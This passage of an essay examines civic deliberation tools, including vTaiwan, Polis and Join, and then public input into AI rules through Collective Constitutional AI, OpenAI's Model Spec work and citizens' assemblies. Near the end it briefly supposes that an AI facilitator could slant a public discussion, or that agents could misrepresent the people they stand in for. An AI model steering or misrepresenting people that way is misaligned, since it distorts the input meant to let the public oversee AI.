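Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) describes a process in four stages. Participants propose an issue at a weekly meeting, and it goes forward only if a government body and the volunteers both take it up. For about a month, the organisers publish background material, ministries answer questions on a forum, and the public votes on statements in Polis. Invited experts and interested parties then discuss the results at a meeting streamed online. Finally, participants and officials turn any rough consensus into a guideline, a policy or a bill. Polis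 therefore supplies the agenda for the streamed meeting, where much of the exchange of reasons happens.

The best-known case concerned UberX, Uber's ride service with private drivers, in 2015. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that voters split within days into a pro-Uber group and an anti-Uber group about twice as large. People then began writing statements that might appeal to both sides, on subjects such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven statements received almost universal approval, including that private passenger vehicles should be registered and that drivers should be free to work for several fleets and platforms.

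Audrey Tang, a programmer from the movement who later became digital minister, took the statements to a meeting with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. In the transcript on archive.tw (2015), a transport ministry official said he had come to listen as well as to give the government's position. The government then adopted rules along the lines of the seven statements, according to MIT Technology Review.

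The dispute continued in December 2016, when parliament raised the fines for drivers on the Uber app to as much as T$25 million. Uber called this a "rushed decision, taken without consultation" (Fortune, 2016). The company suspended its service in February 2017 and returned in April with ten licensed car rental firms (Taipei Times, 2017). A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) attacked a new "Uber clause" that made it harder to become an Uber driver. Uber eventually agreed to work within the government's Multi Purpose Taxi scheme, the second time it had changed its business model under official guidance.

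This history shows the limits of agreement on general statements. One of the seven statements called for a "fair regulatory regime", which a taxi driver and an Uber driver could both support while wanting opposite rules. Polis's scoring favours such statements because they win votes in every group. The seven statements gave the government a starting point, and Uber eventually worked with licensed vehicles, but the parties spent years fighting over the details.

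### What became of vTaiwan's proposals

Accounts of vTaiwan's success differ. vTaiwan (2018) reported on its project page that 26 cases had gone through the process and that 80% had led to "some decisive government action", which would be about 21. Participedia makes the stronger claim that the government has carried out over 80% of vTaiwan's proposals. The Tyee (2020), a Canadian news site, mentions around a dozen laws and regulations in force. These figures are compatible if "action" includes steps short of a law.

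The proposed rules for online alcohol sales, for example, got as far as a bill but never became law. In 2016, about 450 people worked out rules to keep children from buying alcohol, under which buyers would pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores. The government put the suggestions into a bill within weeks. Tsai Ing-wen became president that year, and her administration withdrew all pending bills, including this one.

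Sources differ on how many people took part in vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, gives the size of the exercise as more than 200,000 people in its account *vTaiwan*, and MIT Technology Review says that this many took part in discussions. According to Participedia, 200,000 is the size of the mailing list, and the Polis discussions drew between 350 and 2,300 people each, on figures from 2017. vTaiwan itself claims more than 4,000 for the Uber consultation. Participedia and vTaiwan may be counting different things, such as visitors and voters, but 2,300 and 4,000 are both small fractions of the mailing list.

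The critics quoted in MIT Technology Review include several people who helped to create vTaiwan. Jason Hsu, an activist who became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore the results. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned of "openwashing", meaning consultations that only appear open. He also thought the government should have used vTaiwan for pension and labour reform, which matter to more people than the digital economy. The government kept to digital topics because people who care about them are comfortable with online tools. This made the consultations easier to run, but it also meant that vTaiwan was never used for the questions where a public mandate would have mattered most.

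Officials have a firmer duty to respond on Join, a petition site that the government runs itself. If a petition gains 5,000 supporters, the agencies concerned must give a reasoned response. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describes how a group of businesswomen gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks for a proposal to make menstrual cups easier to buy. The authorities approved the proposal in March 2017. Join has also used Polis for a proposal to cane drunk drivers and other offenders. More than 10,000 people voted, and the statements that won broad agreement were about preventing the crimes instead. By 2018, Join had nearly five million users, and its public was older and less technical than vTaiwan's.

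vTaiwan declined after 2019. In its own account, vTaiwan says that its government counterparts disappeared and that many of its members had moved into public service. It became active again in July 2023, after OpenAI selected a joint project with the British institute Chatham House for a programme on public input into AI. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes a much smaller operation, with five to seven active volunteers, about 50 participants per event and no direct government support. Most participants are between 20 and 40 and well educated.

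vTaiwan's volunteers now use LLMs to summarise opinions, with mixed results. At an event on a new law against fraud, they had an LLM remove emotional wording from participants' comments. The LLM replaced a word that can mean either an ordinary driver or someone who collects cash for fraudsters with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused people. The group therefore has humans check the output. It has no figures on how many policies it has influenced, so it looks for signs such as invitations from agencies. A proposal it submitted through Join, the government's own platform, passed the threshold for a response, so vTaiwan now relies on Join to get an official answer.

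### Who takes part and who has to respond

The largest recent use of Polis among these cases was in Finland. In 2024, the innovation fund Sitra ran "What do you think, Finland?", in which more than 18,000 people voted on statements about a range of policy issues and added their own. The example comes from *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, the main chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which the OECD produced with Bertelsmann Stiftung.

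The study covers 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. Most are pilots or one-off projects, and the most common tools analyse comments, translate or answer questions, so an automated facilitator like D-Agree's is still unusual. The OECD collected the cases through desk research and warns that they don't represent AI use in general. Some of the study's details also need checking. For instance, it describes the Habermas Machine's trial as a virtual assembly of 5,734 people, but that was the total for all the experiments, and the assembly had 200.

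| Consultation | Who took part | What officials undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| D-Agree in Nagoya, 2018 | 157 registered residents | Summarise the discussion and put ideas to a vote |
| D-Agree in Kabul, to 2021 | Over 12,000 members, 16.9% of them women | Consider residents' suggestions in plans |
| D-Agree in five Afghan cities, 2022 | 749 people, about 82% of them men | Nothing; researchers ran the trial |
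| vTaiwan, 2015 to 2019 | Hundreds or thousands of volunteers per issue | Answer questions, but not follow the results |
| vTaiwan since 2024 | About 50 people per event | Nothing |
| Join | Nearly five million users by 2018 | Give reasons for accepting or rejecting a petition with 5,000 supporters |

In all these cases, people chose whether to take part. The Finnish consultation had over a hundred times as many participants as Nagoya's had registered users, but a large group of volunteers can be as unrepresentative as a small one. The Habermas Machine's assembly was far smaller but demographically representative of the British population. A city could combine the two approaches by opening a discussion to everyone and then asking a representative sample to judge the results.

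Better software also can't make officials respond. The OECD concludes that AI tools cannot close the gap between public participation and subsequent decisions, and it attributes that gap partly to a lack of political will. Join's 5,000-signature rule addresses the gap directly and would work the same way without AI. Such rules could matter a good deal to people deciding whether to take part, since fewer than one in three people in the OECD's 2023 survey thought their government would adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation.

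## Public input into how AI systems behave

When a company asks the public how its AI should behave, people state principles or vote on them, researchers turn the results into rules, and engineers train a model on those rules or test it against them. The company can discard any of the public's input at any of these stages, and no rule like Join's 5,000-signature rule requires it to explain why.

### From votes to a trained model

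Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) went through all of these steps in 2023. CIP had created "Alignment Assemblies" earlier that year to work out how public input could shape AI. It saw Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic used to train Claude, as a promising starting point. The "constitution" is a list of written principles. For each prompt in a database, a grader model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices determine what the training rewards. Anthropic's employees had written the list, so replacing it was a fairly direct way to put other people's values into the model.

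Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. (The survey company's tools could not track race.) Participants voted in Polis on how a chatbot should behave and could add statements of their own after 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (Both published accounts give 34 votes per person, but that is the average per statement.)

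The researchers admitted only people who knew something about generative AI, because unscreened volunteers in the pilots had written off-topic or meaningless statements. Huang and colleagues argue that the screening did little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But according to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), recruits had to have discussed generative AI in the past month and read about it in the past four months. This test is much stricter than having heard of ChatGPT, and it probably excluded many people whom AI will still affect.

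CIP then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that this kind of training could not fulfil, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275 statements. The team ranked these by group-informed consensus, the Polis score that rewards agreement in every opinion group. To set a cut-off, they counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the top public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. With two opinion groups, this means about 85% agreement in each if both groups liked a statement equally.

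The team chose this cut-off because they knew the training worked with a list of roughly that size. Even so, the length of the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were used.

The team merged similar statements, so that three about racism, sexism and discrimination became a single principle. Anthropic admits that the team is unsure this was the right choice, and that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better. The team also reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public's list ended up with 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for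 people with disabilities.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises written constitutions because they let the public see and debate the values that go into a model, but objects that the collective process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the score requires support in both opinion groups. However, a minority too small or scattered to form its own group doesn't get this protection.

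To measure the effect, the team trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did almost equally well on tests of language understanding and school mathematics. On a benchmark that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out key information, the model with the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories. Anthropic describes the difference as "clear but small". This difference may understate what a public constitution can do, because the team trained both models on the same prompts, and some of the public's principles had little relevance to those prompts.

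It is unclear which model did better on harm. Huang and colleagues report a barely significant gap between the models on "harmlessness", but they label the same score "harmfulness" in their table and interpret it in the text as a difference in helpfulness. Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

The publicly guided model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans of every political leaning. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for impartiality, and an impartial chatbot will not answer a survey as they would. Resemblance to public opinion is therefore a poor measure of whether a model follows the public's wishes. A better measure would check the model's behaviour against each principle in its constitution, which Huang and colleagues did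 not do. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing such constitutions, notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

Participants read in the instructions that the exercise would produce rules for training a chatbot, and it did. But the chatbot was a research model, and Anthropic did not have to include the public's principles in the Claude its customers use.

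### What OpenAI did with the public's answers

OpenAI began with *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. vTaiwan's project with Chatham House came out of this programme. Another team produced guidelines for AI assistants that each won over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information.

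OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. It also reports that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and so viewed the models' behaviour more favourably, and that some participants were nervous about the use of AI in writing policy. Because the grants paid for experiments, OpenAI could ignore the rules participants favoured, although it did set up a team to build public input into its models.

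That team's work centred on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, but did not review the Spec itself. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, then looked at where the two rankings differed.

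People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the Spec than it appears, because the model had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI concedes probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. A model that already favours answers people like would agree with them to some extent whatever the Spec said.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI's researchers turned them into proposals, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, describes two that were not adopted. Participants wanted the models to write more tailored political content, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. They also supported erotica for consenting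 adults, which OpenAI deferred pending more research.

The first refusal is defensible, because someone judging a single tailored message has no particular reason to consider the effect of sending a million. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each answer without weighing such trade-offs. But it did not ask them about its final proposals, so nobody knows whether the argument about scale would have changed their minds.

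OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that staff from across the company also approve final updates, with public feedback as one input among several. OpenAI's comment form, *The Model Spec Feedback*, is closed.

### Assemblies outside the companies

Other people want to take at least part of the decision away from the companies. Frazier (2026) introduces an October interview with Audrey Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* by pointing out that polls give only a broad idea of how the public might judge proposals for regulating AI. Unlike poll respondents, members of an assembly can hear evidence and question one another before they answer.

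In Taiwan, Tang has been promoting what organisers call "reverse alignment". According to SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), the transcript of a public event in August, this means redesigning institutions and AI infrastructure so that people and communities can still understand, question, modify, repair and leave AI systems. The audience submitted questions in advance and voted on one another's, and Tang planned to give the most popular ones the most time. The discussion also covered a useful principle for deciding where the public needs firm control, which is to experiment freely where mistakes are reversible and to add testing, accountability and institutional limits where they are not. The audience could influence the agenda, but the event, like vTaiwan's own, did not bind any company or ministry.

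In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect the members from pressure, but it would also leave them without an obvious way to enforce their decisions, since it is governments that can fine a company or withdraw its product.

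The Citizens' Track on AI is trying to attach assemblies to an existing international process. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Connected by Data provides an interim secretariat. The campaign launched a white paper around a series of events in Geneva in July 2026, and at the end of that month it published recommendations for the next United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September, it scheduled workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. For now it is a campaign for a process, and governments and AI companies can ignore its recommendations.

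### Ito's Hyperdemocracy

Ito's own programme, Hyperdemocracy, is about how large numbers of people can reach agreement on any subject. Its agents would mediate discussions on people's behalf and collect opinions and preferences. Ito wants the agents to stay attentive to each participant's feelings, according to his abstract for a talk at Mie University in July 2025.

He also names the main difficulty, which the JST project outline describes as a trade-off between agreement that people actively work out and find satisfying, and "super-efficient and super-rational" agreement among agents. In the traffic example, agents for drivers, bus passengers and shop owners could compare thousands of combinations of charges and exemptions overnight and settle on a deal, but nobody would have persuaded the residents to accept it. If the agents stopped to explain each concession, the residents might come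 to see the deal as their own, but the process would lose much of its speed.

According to the outline, the system solves this trade-off, but the outline does not explain how, or what would count as success. The laboratory has other projects on both sides of the trade-off. Kyoto University's *Research Projects* lists one whose agents are meant to reach "creative agreements that even humans do not notice", and another that adapts negotiating agents to the limits of real people, who tire of long negotiations. Ito reports that in fiscal 2024 his group worked with social scientists on a measure of discussion quality that an LLM can apply automatically. Such a measure could show whether a discussion was well argued, but the project would need to ask people whether they felt that the outcome was theirs.

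None of these descriptions proposes using D-Agree or Hyperdemocracy to decide how AI systems should behave. The closest work is "Self-Agreement" by Shiyao Ding and Ito, listed in Ito's 2023 report to JST. According to its title, it is about fine-tuning language models to find agreement among diverse opinions, which is a different task from asking the public how a model should behave. The three possibilities below are therefore inferences from Ito's work, not his proposals.

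### Asking for reasons and trade-offs

Prompted discussion might provide the guidance on trade-offs that the votes left out. The public constitution tells the model to be truthful and friendly, but not what to do when these conflict, such as when a user proudly presents a business plan that will lose their savings. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, and suggest that letting participants deliberate could produce a more reflective result.

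The consensus score widens the gap by keeping statements that divided the two opinion groups out of the constitution. One excluded statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Users will still ask the model questions on which these two values conflict.

D-Agree's agent could treat each conflict over how an AI should behave as an issue, such as "How blunt should a chatbot be about a bad plan?" Participants would propose several ideas, and the agent would ask for the merits and drawbacks of each. Someone might answer that bluntness matters more when the user is about to sign a loan, which is close to a usable rule.

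The strongest objection is that a company can collect reasons without holding a discussion. OpenAI's participants explained their rankings in writing. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) went further by pairing contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria drawn from a crowd, so that others can inspect why people preferred an answer. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings the researchers had held back. D-Agree has no comparable result because its trials counted posts and ideas but did not test the quality of the reasons. Discussion also gives researchers more text to turn into rules, and so more chances to impose their own judgement.

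The objection is a good one when people's first thoughts are enough. It is weaker for cases like tailored political content, where participants needed to hear a consideration they hadn't thought of. Researchers could compare the two approaches directly and fairly easily. They could have one group write down its reasons privately and another discuss the same conflicts with D-Agree's agent, then check which group's rules better predicted what people want in new cases.

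### An AI facilitator in a discussion about AI

If a company used a chatbot to run a public discussion about chatbots, the chatbot could bias the result without arguing for anything. If it asked for the merits of a restriction more often than its drawbacks, it would collect more merits. Ito's 2021 paper on the facilitation agent left the related question of polarisation for later study, whereas the JST outline lists group polarisation among the problems that agents will solve.

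Participants may also already be more favourable to AI than the public. OpenAI's grant teams saw this among people recruited online, and in the German survey, people who saw more risks in AI were less willing to join an AI-run event. If so, few participants would object to a slanted prompt.

The best reply is that human facilitators are biased too, and that people made the doubtful choices in Collective Constitutional AI. A city or company can publish all of a rule-based agent's stock messages, which it can't do with a human chair's instincts. Tang (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Referees Can Help* that public AI referees can shift online debates from whose side people are on to what is actually happening.

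This reply shows that replacing the software with people would not remove bias, but it does not address scale. Human chairs have different biases, some of which may cancel out across a hundred discussions, while one model could repeat the same bias in all of them. The model's supplier also matters, because an AI company has a commercial interest in what the public decides about AI. An organiser could assign discussions at random to human facilitators, D-Agree's rules and LLMs from rival companies, then compare the conclusions. If they varied with the facilitator, they would not be a reliable guide to what the public wants. One of OpenAI's grant teams also found that the public still regarded a process as trustworthy when it combined AI with non-AI steps, such as a final vote.

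### Agents that speak for absent people

Agents that speak for people could lead those people to participate less themselves. In the Indonesian trials, discussions among agents discouraged people from joining in.

There is also evidence in favor of using agents. Ito's 2023 report to JST lists a paper by Rafik Hadfi, Ito and others. Its title states that conversational agents enhance women's contribution to online debates. That would be valuable in a setting like Kabul, where few women took part. Ito's 2024 report describes an experiment in which people brainstormed with agents in different roles, and the number and variety of ideas increased. Many busy people would also go unrepresented without an agent.

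These findings support using agents to help people contribute more than they support using agents to contribute in people's place. A higher count of ideas does not show whether the people or the agents came up with them. The difference matters especially when the subject is AI itself, because a company that trains a model on the opinions of LLM-based agents is partly training it on another model's predictions of what people would say, and could easily mistake those predictions for people's consent.

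An agent's knowledge of its user also goes out of date. OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions about AI can change from day to day, so an agent that interviewed someone in spring may misrepresent them by summer. It should at least check with that person before agreeing to anything.

People also cannot delegate some benefits of taking part. Two of the grant teams found that people who had deliberated about AI policy became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. An agent could attend for them and report the outcome, but they would miss the experience of deliberating.
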